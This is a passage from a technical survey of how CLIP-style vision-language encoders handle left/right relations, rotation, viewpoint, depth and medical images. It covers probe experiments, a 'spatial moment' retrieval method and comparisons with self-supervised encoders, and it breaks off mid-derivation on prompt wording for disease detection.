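A score near chance does not reveal whether the pooled vector lacks the relation or the captions fail to pick it up. In *Discarded or Unreachable*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou separate the two possibilities with mirror images. Let x be the pooled vector of an image and x′ that of its mirror image. Half their sum and half their difference are

$$x^{+}=\frac{x+x'}{2},\qquad x^{-}=\frac{x-x'}{2}$$

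The two parts add up to x. Mirroring the image swaps x and x′, which leaves x⁺ unchanged and turns x⁻ into −x⁻. For any caption vector y, the difference between the two similarity scores is

$$x\cdot y-x'\cdot y=(x^{+}+x^{-})\cdot y-(x^{+}-x^{-})\cdot y=2\,x^{-}\cdot y$$

A caption therefore scores higher with an image than with its mirror image only if x⁻ · y is positive. Linear probes can likewise use only x⁻, the reversed part, to tell the two images apart. This part has a length of about 0.05, compared with 1 for the whole vector, so even a caption vector pointing exactly along it would separate the two scores by only about 0.1.

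### Clean photographs: an access failure

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten encoders: five ViT-B/16 models trained on different web collections, three sizes of SigLIP 2 and two convolutional CLIP models. On the 206 What's Up photographs with an object to the left or right of a table or chair, a linear probe on the reversed part was 77.1% to 99.0% accurate, depending on the encoder, compared with 65.0% to 93.7% for a probe on the whole pooled vector. Removing x⁺, the rest of the vector, probably helps because it contains details of the objects that make left and right harder to learn from so few photographs.

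The similarity score did no better than guessing at telling left from right. The researchers compared each photograph with its mirror image under the same caption, then repeated the comparison with the opposite caption, because a model may score one version of a picture higher regardless of the caption. In their upside-down test, for example, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored the upright photograph higher 68.9% of the time with the correct caption, but also 66.0% of the time with the wrong one. After the researchers corrected for this bias, left/right scores were between 47.1% and 51.0%.

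Better wording hardly helped. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings scored 48% to 56%. The researchers then generated a million captions for each encoder, chose the best pair on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Nine encoders had median scores between 49.0% and 55.8%. The tenth, a ConvNeXt version of CLIP, reached 67.8% over 20 splits, with a caption that began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket". The search doesn't rule out a good caption for the other nine, but a user is unlikely to find one.

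The problem is one of direction. Let d be the difference between the average image vectors of the "left" and "right" photographs, and w the difference between the two caption vectors. The average advantage of the right caption depends on

$$w\cdot d=\|w\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two differences. The probe results show that d is large enough to be useful. But for the ordinary phrasings, w was nearly perpendicular to the direction a probe uses, with cosines between −0.071 and 0.079. Unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions have cosines of about this size.

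The text vectors also barely differ. Hoehing and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.989 between CLIP's vectors for "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y". *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* traced where the text encoder loses the relation. The experiment changed one relation in a caption of up to five sentences, then used probes to identify the new relation from 16 options. The probes were right 99% of the time from the vectors at the relation's own words, but only 13% of the time from the end marker, which CLIP compares with images. The text encoder therefore has its own pooling failure. It also keeps little of the word order, since a probe could tell "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" with only 57.4% accuracy.

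Wording can affect accuracy on other relations. Kamath and colleagues found that two OpenCLIP models averaged 52% when choosing which of two objects was "behind" the other, but 67% when the captions used "in the background" instead. The second phrase is far more common in web captions.

The probe results on What's Up do not show that the pooled vector records which object is where. The table or chair stays at the centre of the picture and only the small object moves, so the vector only needs to record that something small is on the left. The access failure is real, because the vector holds enough information to choose the right caption, but it applies to very simple pictures. On VSR's cluttered photographs, a probe on the pooled vector scored 47.5% to 52.7%, about the same as guessing.

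"On" and "under" are easier to tell apart than "left" and "right". A probe distinguished them in every held-out What's Up pair, and the correct photograph had the higher similarity score 50.5% to 72.8% of the time, depending on the encoder. But an object under a chair is often partly hidden, so the models may be responding to its appearance rather than its position.

### Composite pictures: a pooling failure

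To remove these cues, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut pairs of objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them on a plain background. They made four versions of each picture by rotating the line between the objects in steps of 90 degrees while keeping the objects upright, so that object A is to the right of object B, then below it, to its left and above it. The "left" and "right" versions differ only in that the two objects have swapped places. The researchers made 300 such sets.

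From the pooled vector, a probe could tell whether the objects were side by side or one above the other at least 99.8% of the time. But it could not reliably tell which object was on which side. The table gives the results for five of the ten encoders, in per cent:

| Encoder | What's Up: probe on the reversed part | What's Up: similarity score | Composites: which side, from the pooled vector | Composites: all four relations, from patch features |
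|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 81.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 91.3 | 47.1 | 58.7 | 81.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 99.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 95.1 |
| SigLIP 2 base | 86.3 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 96.7 |
| SigLIP 2 so400m | 93.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 98.6 |

A probe on the patch features of the same pictures recovers the full answer 81% to 99% of the time, so the information disappears during pooling. After pooling, the probes for nine of the ten encoders stayed below 60% on every version of the test, including one with photographic backgrounds. OpenAI's ResNet-50 is a partial exception, because its probe reached 62.8% on a subset of the pictures.

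The researchers also tried three kinds of nonlinear classifier to check whether the linear probe had missed something. Of 80 combinations of encoder, classifier and input, only one exceeded 60%, again with the ResNet-50. When the researchers planted an artificial nonlinear signal of the same strength in the same vectors, the classifiers found it at least 97.8% of the time, so weak classifiers or too little data are unlikely to explain the low scores.

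### The spatial moment

Because the patch features still contain the relation in both cases, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou calculate it from them directly. Let pⱼ be the feature of patch j, and uⱼ its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The horizontal spatial moment m is the average of the patch features after multiplying each by its position:

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_j\,p_j,\qquad m\cdot y=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_j\,(p_j\cdot y)$$

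If y is the text vector for "a photo of a dog", m · y is positive when the patches that resemble a dog are mostly on the right and negative when they are mostly on the left. The spatial score for the query "A to the left of B" is m · (y_B − y_A). The score for "right of" swaps A and B, and the scores for "above" and "below" use vertical positions in the same way.

Here is an example with invented similarities, for a picture that is only four patches wide. A dog fills the first patch and a sofa the last two:

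| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Similarity to "dog" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Similarity to "sofa" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The moment is (−0.225 − 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.075) / 4 = −0.0375 for the dog and (−0.075 − 0.025 + 0.075 + 0.225) / 4 = 0.05 for the sofa. The spatial score for "a dog to the left of a sofa" is therefore 0.05 − (−0.0375) = 0.0875. In the mirror image, every position changes sign, so the score becomes −0.0875. If the patch features stay the same, the plain average of the similarities is 0.15 for the dog and 0.20 for the sofa in both pictures, so average pooling cannot distinguish the two pictures.

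The patch features must be comparable with text vectors, which CLIP's training ensures only for the pooled vector. Putting each patch separately through the final layers works badly. With such features, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 13.1% on What's Up's left/right pairs, far below guessing. The researchers instead split the pooled vector into contributions from the patches. Suppose the encoder averages features hⱼ with weights that add up to 1, to get μ, and its final layers g turn this into x = g(μ). They define

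$$p_j=g(\mu)+J\,(h_j-\mu)$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at μ. The weighted average of hⱼ − μ is zero, so the weighted average of the pⱼ is exactly x. With these features, the same encoder scored 77.2%, without any training.

For image search, the system stores the pooled vector along with the horizontal and vertical moments, which are scaled to length 1. That makes three vectors per image, compared with 197 for the dense similarity maps of Kang and colleagues. The system adds the spatial score to the ordinary similarity score, weighted so that the two vary by about the same amount. If a query names no spatial relation, the system uses only the ordinary score.

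Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested this on 118,287 COCO photographs. For each of 6,595 left/right queries, they compared a correct photograph with others that contained the same two kinds of object the other way round. The correct photograph got the higher ordinary score 51.0% to 52.7% of the time, depending on the encoder. Adding the spatial moment to the score raised this to between 80.8% and 96.2%. For above/below queries, the figure with the spatial moment was 78.1% to 93.1%. When the correct photograph was ranked against 20 reversed ones at once, it came first in 36.5% to 75.3% of left/right queries, up from about 5% with the ordinary score.

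The researchers labelled these photographs by the centres of the objects' boxes, which suits a method that estimates average positions. An object detector that compared box centres did about as well as the spatial moment with SigLIP 2 encoders. Both scored 99.0% on What's Up, and on VSR the detector scored 77.5% and the spatial moment 76.3%. But the detector has to process each image again for every new query, or store boxes and labels for everything it might have to find.

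The main results also depend on the software being given the two objects and the relation. When a language model rephrased the queries freely, a simple parser could extract this information from only 37% of the left/right queries, and average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 62.8%. The software also gives each object only one position, so the positions of two dogs on either side of a sofa would average out to the middle. On a separate set of queries with repeated or very small objects, accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower.

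The spatial moment makes ordinary caption search less accurate. The parser found a spatial relation in 6.5% of COCO captions, and for these the right photograph ranked first 19% to 30% of the time with the spatial moment, compared with 29% to 53% without it. Many unrelated photographs happen to match the described layout, and the spatial score can lift them above the right one. The method is therefore best suited to reordering pictures already known to contain both objects. It does not cover "in front of" or "behind".

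### Training with relational captions

The spatial moment does not improve CLIP's own similarity score, and better captions did not fix that score in the 24 models mentioned earlier. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained these ViT-B/32 models on 373,528 annotated photographs. Training on captions with randomly chosen relations gave the same result as training on true ones. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" captions had a similarity of 0.987. This fits the earlier calculation that telling them apart barely reduces the contrastive loss.

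In three further runs, the researchers tried the obvious remedy of putting each photograph's mirror image in the same batch, with "left" and "right" swapped in its caption. Accuracy was between 47.1% and 52.9%, compared with 39.8% to 48.5% in three runs that used the same pictures but put each photograph and its mirror image in different batches.

Kamath and colleagues had also tried training CLIP with swapped captions, without success. They fine-tuned it on 4 million image-caption pairs from the web whose captions contained spatial words, and gave each pair a second caption with the opposite relation. The training loss stayed at 5.0. They concluded that the model could narrow the choice to two captions but not decide between them. A model that did this would have a loss of about 0.69 (log 2), however, so training seems to have failed more broadly, unless their software scaled the loss differently.

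Hoehing and colleagues had some success with artificial scenes. They generated pictures of 867 kinds of object and pasted random pairs of objects onto backgrounds, making a second version of each scene with the two objects swapped. They put both versions, with their captions, in the same training batch. These scenes made up 64 of the 512 image-caption pairs in each batch, and the rest came from COCO. After fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy on ARO's left/right items rose from 49% to 56–57%. The test uses real photographs, and with 15,482 items, the result is clearly better than guessing. The gain is still small, although some of the test captions are too ambiguous even for people.

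The similarity between "left" and "right" captions fell from 0.989 to 0.595. Part of that drop occurred because the vectors spread out in general, since the similarity between two random nouns also fell, from 0.79 to 0.17.

### How a small model learns left from right

In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) got much better results with tiny scenes. Their images are strips of ten pixels in which each object is one pixel, numbered by type. A typical caption is "17 is on the left of 19". They trained small image and text encoders with CLIP's loss, then tested them on pairs of object types that had never appeared together. With enough object types in training, the encoders learned the relation and applied it to the new pairs. A greater variety of positions made little difference. On 4 × 4 pixel grids, accuracy on new pairs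 reached 98%.

The researchers then looked for the mechanism in an image encoder with a single layer. There, the class token takes a weighted average of the pixels' vectors, and the weight of pixel j grows with a number aⱼ. Each vector that enters the layer is the sum of a content vector e and a position vector q. With c for the class token and W for a learned matrix, the main part of aⱼ is

$$(e_c+q_c)^{\top}W(e_j+q_j)=e_c^{\top}We_j+e_c^{\top}Wq_j+q_c^{\top}We_j+q_c^{\top}Wq_j$$

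The important term, e_cᵀWqⱼ, depends on the pixel's position, not its content. In one of the layer's four attention heads, it increased steadily from left to right, so the class token gave more weight to the right-hand object, whichever type it was. The other heads favoured the left-hand object. Swapping the objects therefore changes the pooled vector. Yamamoto and colleagues call this left-right symmetry breaking. When they set the term to zero, accuracy fell to around 50%, although the model still recognised which objects were present. Models that failed on new pairs did not have this horizontal gradient in the term.

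These position-dependent weights work much like uⱼ in the spatial moment. They let a single vector represent both the objects and their order, at least in tiny scenes, despite Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument. It is unknown whether large CLIP models have similar gradients.

The text encoder needed only one layer to learn the relation when every caption used "left of". It needed a second layer when the training captions also included the equivalent "right of" wording, such as "19 is on the right of 17" for "17 is on the left of 19".

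### Why the training results differ

| Training | Reversed scene in the same batch | Test | Left/right accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou: 24 models, photographs | Only by chance | What's Up | 50.0% on average |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou: three models, photographs and mirror images | Always | What's Up | 47.1–52.9% |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou: fine-tuned on rendered scenes | Always | What's Up | 48.5% |
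| Hoehing and colleagues: fine-tuned on pasted objects and COCO | Always, for pasted objects | Visual Genome photographs | 56–57% |
| Yamamoto and colleagues: small models, 4 × 4 grids | Often | Grids with new pairs | 98% |

Guessing would score 50% on all of these tests except the last, where the model chooses among all the captions.

Batch composition explains part of the contrast. In a typical experiment with strips, Yamamoto and colleagues used 2,200 training images in batches of 50, with ten images for each ordered pair of objects, so an image would share its batch with a reversed scene about one time in five. This happens much less often among varied photographs, and their captions usually differ in other ways. But reversed scenes are evidently not enough, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models did not learn from them.

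The similarity between training and test pictures seems to matter more. The small models were tested on new pairs, but in the same kind of picture they were trained on. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's model for rendered scenes fitted its training data almost perfectly but performed at chance on What's Up. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also trained small attention modules to read the relation from frozen patch features of composite pictures. These scored at least 98% on new composites, but below 60% on What's Up in 29 of 30 cases. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP on captions about positions in COCO and Visual Genome photographs. Accuracy rose from about 47% to between 60% and 64% on similar photographs, but fell from 31.0% to 26.7% on What's Up.

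The disagreement with Hoehing and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. The What's Up test has only 206 left/right comparisons, so the 95% margin of error for a single model is about 7 points, as large as the gain Hoehing and colleagues reported. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou updated all of CLIP's weights, they also used a learning rate a hundred times lower than Hoehing's group did and trained for only 2,000 steps. Their results rule out a large improvement under those conditions, but not a gain of a few points from longer or stronger training.

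## Rotation, viewpoint and distance

"Left" and "right" are everyday words, but angles and distances are continuous, so a tester has to divide them into classes and choose a phrase for each. A low score may be due to the phrases as much as to the model.

### Captions for ranges of distance

OpenAI's captions for KITTI, the photographs from a moving car, show how hard this is. The model has to say how far away the nearest vehicle is:

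| Nearest vehicle | OpenAI's caption | A picture that fits the caption but belongs to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 m | "a photo i took of a car on my left or right side." | A car 15 m away in the next lane |
| 8 to 20 m | "a photo i took with a car nearby." | A car 5 m ahead |
| Over 20 m | "a photo i took with a car in the distance." | One car 6 m ahead and another 60 m ahead |
| None | "a photo i took with no car." | A lorry 10 m ahead |

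The first caption gives a direction instead of a distance. The captions all omit that only the nearest vehicle counts and that the class borders are at 8 and 20 metres. The classes also cover unequal ranges of distance. In a sample of 32 frames, vehicles at 7.2 and 8.9 metres fall into different classes, while those at 21 and 75 metres share one.

That sample comes from a discussion of the CLIP benchmark software. In *Potential using mis-ordered KITTI prompt*, the GitHub user haooooooqi (2022) suspected that the software had swapped the first and third captions. A maintainer printed the distances and found that the order was right. Yet an open ViT-L/14 had scored 29.3% with the wrong order, which the maintainer understood to be an improvement. Swapping the captions changes only which answer counts as correct, not which caption the model picks. If the wrong order did score higher, then in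 choosing between these two captions the model got the distance wrong more often than right.

More exact wording might not help. "The nearest vehicle is between 8 and 20 metres away" is unambiguous, but people rarely write such captions, so CLIP has had little chance to learn which images match them. Poor caption wording could account for much of the gap between ViT-L/14's 23.1% with the captions and its 64.7% with a linear probe, which learns the boundaries between distance categories from labelled examples. It cannot explain why the probe also does worse than a fully trained network.

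The other tasks of this kind are even harder to put into words. Describing a dSprites shape as "turned by 100 degrees" only makes sense if its starting orientation is known. SmallNORB's camera elevations are only 5 degrees apart, and its viewing directions around the toy are 20 degrees apart. A second CLEVR task is to estimate the distance to the nearest shape, but OpenAI published captions only for the counting task. Zhai and colleagues score all these tasks by plain accuracy, so an answer that is off by one class is marked as wrong as one in the opposite direction. Zero-shot scores near chance on such tasks are therefore weak evidence about what information the image encoder captures.

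### Rotated and altered photographs

Rotation is easier to describe when the picture as a whole has been turned, since "upside down" is an ordinary phrase. Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, altered captioned photographs from the Flickr8k collection in 24 ways, including rotations, flips, blurring and changes of colour. They added a description of the change to each caption, such as "this image has decreased sharpness", and ran three tests:

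1. Does the new caption score higher with the altered photograph than with the original?
2. Does the altered photograph score higher with the new caption than with the old one?
3. Which of 27 descriptions of changes, without the rest of the caption, scores highest with the altered photograph?

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 3, right answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
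| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.8% | 98.7% | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.9% | 99.6% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.1% | 98.2% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| SigLIP base | 45.8% | 64.4% | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| SigLIP base, multilingual | 47.2% | 47.4% | 3.2% | 18.1% |

The first two tests say little about whether the models recognise the changes. Let x and x′ be the vectors of the original and the altered photograph, and y and y′ those of the old and the new caption. Test 1 checks whether x′ · y′ is greater than x · y′. But an upside-down dog may also be a worse match for the word "dog", which lowers the score whatever the caption says about rotation. Test 2 checks whether x′ · y′ is greater than x′ · y, so a model that simply prefers the longer caption can get almost everything right. A test free of both biases would use all four scores:

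$$(x'-x)\cdot(y'-y)>0$$

Test 3 is better evidence, and all five models did no better than guessing on it. For most of the changes, they never chose the right description, so they probably gave the same few answers to most pictures. The test is partly unfair, because nobody can tell from a single photograph whether it has been mirrored or cropped. But people would easily recognise inverted colours or an upside-down street.

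Anis and colleagues suggest that the models fail to understand such changes because they have become invariant to them. Invariance is useful for recognition, since a dog in a tilted photograph is still a dog. Strict invariance means that x′ equals x, so neither a caption nor a probe could tell the two pictures apart. A model can also fail to identify a rotation that does change the image's vector, if that change is unrelated to the difference between the captions.

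CLIP seems to have the second problem, at least with upside-down pictures. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 tended to score the upright photograph higher regardless of the caption, so its vector changes when a picture is inverted. The vector changes much less when a picture is mirrored. The part that mirroring reverses has a length of about 0.05, which implies a cosine of about 0.995 between a photograph and its mirror image. The question is open for other rotations because Anis and colleagues did not train probes.

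Little in CLIP's training required it to learn about rotation. Radford and colleagues did not rotate or flip the training images, and a caption that names a dog is equally true at any angle. Other networks have learned to recognise rotation when trained to do so. In the 2019 VTAB study, a network pretrained to recognise how far a picture had been turned averaged 59.6% across the 19 tasks, compared with 42.1% for a network without pretraining. This was the best result for learning without labels. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images alone, also did slightly better on the structured tasks than networks trained on ImageNet labels. Zhai and colleagues concluded that training on labels makes a network ignore features that these tasks need. Captions that only name objects may have a similar effect.

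### Viewpoint

Rotating an object in space is a different problem from rotating the picture, because it brings new sides into view. *ImageNet3D* (2024) trained linear probes to estimate an object's pose from the class token of several frozen encoders, counting an answer as correct if it was within 30 degrees. The self-supervised DINOv2 was clearly the best, followed by two other self-supervised networks, MAE and DINO, and a depth estimator called MiDaS. The multimodal model in the comparison was not among the top four. The encoders differed much less on this test than the same kinds of encoder do in tests of depth.

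Another test checks whether patch features stay the same as the camera moves. Given two photographs of a toy, the software looks for the patch in the second that is most similar to a patch in the first, such as the left ear. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* that every encoder they tried got worse at this as the angle between the two views grew. Large rotations of the object within the picture also caused errors. When chairs were seen from very different angles, features from the image generator Stable Diffusion often matched a leg in one picture to the wrong leg in the other.

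### Reading distance through words

DepthCLIP, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Understand Depth?*, introduced, tries to get distances in metres out of CLIP without any training. It takes the features of CLIP's ResNet-50 before the final pooling and compares each one with seven sentences of the form "This object is close". Each sentence stands for a fixed depth:

| Phrase | giant | extremely close | close | not in distance | a little remote | far | unseen |
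|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

A softmax turns the seven similarities into weights w₁ to w₇, and the estimate for that part of the picture is the weighted average of the depths:

$$\hat d=\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_k\,d_k$$

On NYU Depth v2, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, 39.4% of the estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For a wall 4 metres away, an estimate between 3.2 and 5 metres meets that standard. Random depths between 0 and 10 metres would score 14.0%.

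That baseline is too easy to beat, because the researchers chose depths suited to indoor scenes and every estimate must fall between 1 and 3 metres. A fairer comparison would give every pixel the same typical depth. The choice of depths affected accuracy more than the wording of the sentences did. For bathrooms, accuracy was 33.3% with the standard depths, 42.5% with depths from 1 to 2.5 metres and 12.9% with depths from 2 to 4 metres. The phrases may carry some information about which parts of a room are closer, but they do not specify distances in metres.

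Later systems have moved away from readable phrases. *Learning to Adapt CLIP for Few-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) replaced them with vectors learned from a few labelled images. *Lightweight Prompt-Guided CLIP Adaptation for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) describes DepthCLIP as a proof of concept whose coarse output and hand-written prompts limited its practical use. *PureCLIP-Depth* (2026) uses no prompts, and cites an earlier analysis suggesting that CLIP represents depth in a way that may not match human language.

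### Reading distance from patch features

A depth probe is a small network trained without text on the frozen patch features, using images with known depths. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a simple version in which a linear layer gives each pixel a non-negative value for each of 256 depths, evenly spaced between 0 and 10 metres. Dividing the values by their sum turns them into weights, and the estimate is again a weighted average. This method also divides distance into bins, but they are only about 4 centimetres apart, so a near miss adds little error.

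El Banani and colleagues used a convolutional probe that combines features from three layers of the encoder, because they saw no reason why a network should represent distance linearly. These are some of their results from 2024, with the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25:

| Encoder | Trained on | Rooms (NYU) | Single objects (NAVI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | Images and captions | 52.1% | 25.0% |
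| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenCLIP) | Images and captions | 52.5% | 24.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | 63.8% | 36.5% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt (OpenCLIP) | Images and captions | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| DeiT III ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 86.9% | 59.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images alone | 93.4% | 68.8% |

CLIP's depth maps were blurry and seemed to reflect rules of thumb, for example that the floor near the bottom of the picture is close. These rules help less with single objects, which appear in many poses.

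El Banani and colleagues suspected the training objective, but their results do not establish a single cause. The second and fourth encoders in the table were both trained on LAION's captions, yet the convolutional ConvNeXt scored 26 points higher than the Vision Transformer. An encoder trained on captions can therefore still learn useful depth features. Convolutional networks are not better in general, however, since the Vision Transformer beat the ConvNeXt among encoders trained on class labels.

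Newer work suggests that the probe missed much of what CLIP's features can provide. In *SPACE-CLIPv2*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on the frozen patch features of the same OpenAI ViT-B/16, without using text, and reached 86.3% on NYU. The two studies used different procedures, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap. The new decoder reads all 12 layers instead of three and has 18 million trainable weights, so it may infer some of the depth itself from outlines and familiar furniture. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of pictures it was trained on, and was 44.3% on iBims-1, another set of photographs with known depths.

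### Encoders trained without captions

Self-supervised encoders still give better depth estimates when the probe is only linear. *DINOv3* (2025) compared Meta's DINOv3 with the strongest public encoders of the time. The table's depth columns give the root mean squared error in metres, so lower is better. The KITTI test here involves predicting depth at every pixel. The last column gives the share of points on an object that the patch features matched correctly between two views.

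| Encoder | Trained on | NYU | KITTI | Matching (NAVI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, core | Images and captions | 0.590 | 4.119 | 39.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 0.494 | 3.273 | 49.4% |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 0.466 | 3.158 | 55.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.372 | 2.624 | 60.1% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.309 | 2.346 | 64.4% |

The image-text encoders scored slightly higher than DINOv3 with a linear probe on ImageNet, so they are not weaker in general. DINOv3's size (7 billion parameters) explains part of its lead in depth estimation, but DINOv2 is much smaller and its error on NYU is still a quarter lower than SigLIP 2's.

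A likely reason is that DINO training optimizes patch features directly. A student network learns to produce the same summary as a teacher network from different crops of an image, and in DINOv2 and its successors it also learns to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches. CLIP's loss affects patch features only through the pooled vector. However, training without captions is not enough on its own, since Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters, barely beats SigLIP 2 on depth.

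*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports a controlled test of changing what patches learn to predict. The baseline, a DINO-style network trained on ImageNet, had a distance error of 0.474 metres on NYU. Training the network to also predict the position and direction of nearby edges reduced the error to 0.446 metres, with no loss in recognition. Hiding the patches along edges without adding this prediction task did not help. The researchers report that LingBot-Vision, a larger model trained with the full method, matches or beats models trained on DINOv2's and DINOv3's image collections at tasks that need a prediction for every part of a picture.

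Image-text encoders can improve in the same way. Meta trained a version of the Perception Encoder to imitate the features of SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, and the encoder's error on NYU fell from 0.590 to 0.362.

The NYU comparison somewhat favours DINOv2, because its developers selected web images partly for their similarity to NYU's pictures, although they did not use NYU's depth data. This selection cannot explain the whole difference, since DINOv2 also leads the image-text encoders on KITTI and on single objects. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) says that depth probes are not necessarily the best way to compare how well different families of models represent 3D space.

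## Medical images

CLIP models trained on the general web do well above chance on some kinds of medical image and no better than guessing on others. Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BIOMEDICA*, tested several models zero-shot on 35 tasks from medicine and biology. OpenCLIP learned from web captions, and the model introduced in *BiomedCLIP* (2023) learned from 15 million figures in scientific articles. BMC-CLIP is Lozano and colleagues' own model, an OpenCLIP model that they trained further on 6 million such figures. These are the accuracies on the medical tasks, in per cent:

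| Kind of image | Tasks | Average number of classes | Guessing | OpenCLIP | BiomedCLIP | BMC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, tumours | 4 | 5 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 55.8 |
| Tissue, other | 4 | 3 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 42.4 | 38.6 |
| Loose cells | 3 | 6 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 3 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Breast ultrasound | 1 | 2 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 |
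| Retina | 1 | 4 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 43.6 |
| Skin | 1 | 7 | 14.3 | 20.4 | 36.0 | 65.8 |
| Keyhole surgery | 10 | 2 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 53.4 | 55.3 |

Lozano and colleagues list a guessing rate of 28% for skin, but with seven equally common classes it is 14.3%.

Medical pretraining helped on only some kinds of images. Averaged over these eight groups and two from cell biology, OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP both score 41%, compared with about 28% for guessing. BiomedCLIP is better on tissue and skin but worse on X-rays, ultrasound and surgery. BMC-CLIP averages 47.7%, but nearly all of its lead over OpenCLIP comes from one skin task and one retina task. On the other eight of the ten groups, BMC-CLIP and OpenCLIP both average 46%.

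### Which differences from web photographs matter

Medical images look unlike most web photographs. X-rays are grey, for example, and laboratories stain tissue to make its structure visible. General encoders can still produce useful features for them. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, tested models on ten collections of retinal photographs. They report the AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gets 0.5:

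| Models | Method | Diabetic eye disease | Diabetic eye disease needing referral | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, SigLIP 2, MedSigLIP | Zero-shot | 0.547 | 0.596 | 0.488 |
| CLIP, SigLIP 2, MedSigLIP | Linear probe | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.745 |
| EyeCLIP, RET-CLIP, FLAIR | Zero-shot | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.541 |
| EyeCLIP, RET-CLIP, FLAIR | Linear probe | 0.814 | 0.770 | 0.719 |

The first group's image vectors contain much of the information needed, but the similarity score barely reflects it, so this is largely an access failure. This group includes MedSigLIP, which had medical training, so its averages may overstate how well purely general models do. The second group, trained on eye images and text, did better zero-shot but worse with a probe, so its advantage is in matching images with medical words, not in better image features. Among encoders trained without text, general ones also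 beat retina-specific ones on eight of nine collections.

Tissue slides are also too large for an image encoder, so software cuts them into tiles. *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, a study of liver cancer, uses tiles 256 pixels wide. A tile may leave out context that a pathologist would use. However, tiling cannot explain CLIP's poor zero-shot score on PatchCamelyon, because each test image is a single tile and a linear probe does much better on the same tiles.

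Shrinking an X-ray could erase tiny signs of disease, such as a thin fracture line, but the evidence that this limits current models is weak. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares MedSigLIP, Google's medical version of SigLIP, with an older chest X-ray model. MedSigLIP uses images 448 pixels wide and the older model 1,280, yet MedSigLIP has a higher average zero-shot AUC over 13 findings (0.844, compared with 0.824) and a higher AUC for fractures (0.708, compared with 0.637). The two models had different training, so a high-resolution MedSigLIP might do better still.

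The evidence is stronger that classes differing only in degree are hard. MedSigLIP's zero-shot AUC is 0.933 for invasive breast cancer but only 0.721 for grading how abnormal the cell nuclei look. A linear probe gets 0.727 on the grading task, so better prompts would probably not help much. For grading diabetic eye disease from none to severe, however, a probe raises the AUC from 0.759 to 0.857. Glaucoma labels often depend on a cut-off too, such as whether the pale centre of the optic disc is at least 0.6 times as tall as the disc. Every type of model that Restrepo and colleagues tested did worse on glaucoma than on diabetic eye disease, although the collections also differ in how they define glaucoma.

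### Prompt wording and "no pneumonia"

To test for a disease, researchers often compare the image with two phrases, one for its presence and one for its absence. If the phrases have vectors y₁ and y₀, the softmax gives the disease a probability of

$$\frac{e^{100\,x\cdot y_1}}{e^{100\,x\cdot y_1}+e^{100\,x\cdot y_0}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,x\cdot (y_1-y_0)}}$$

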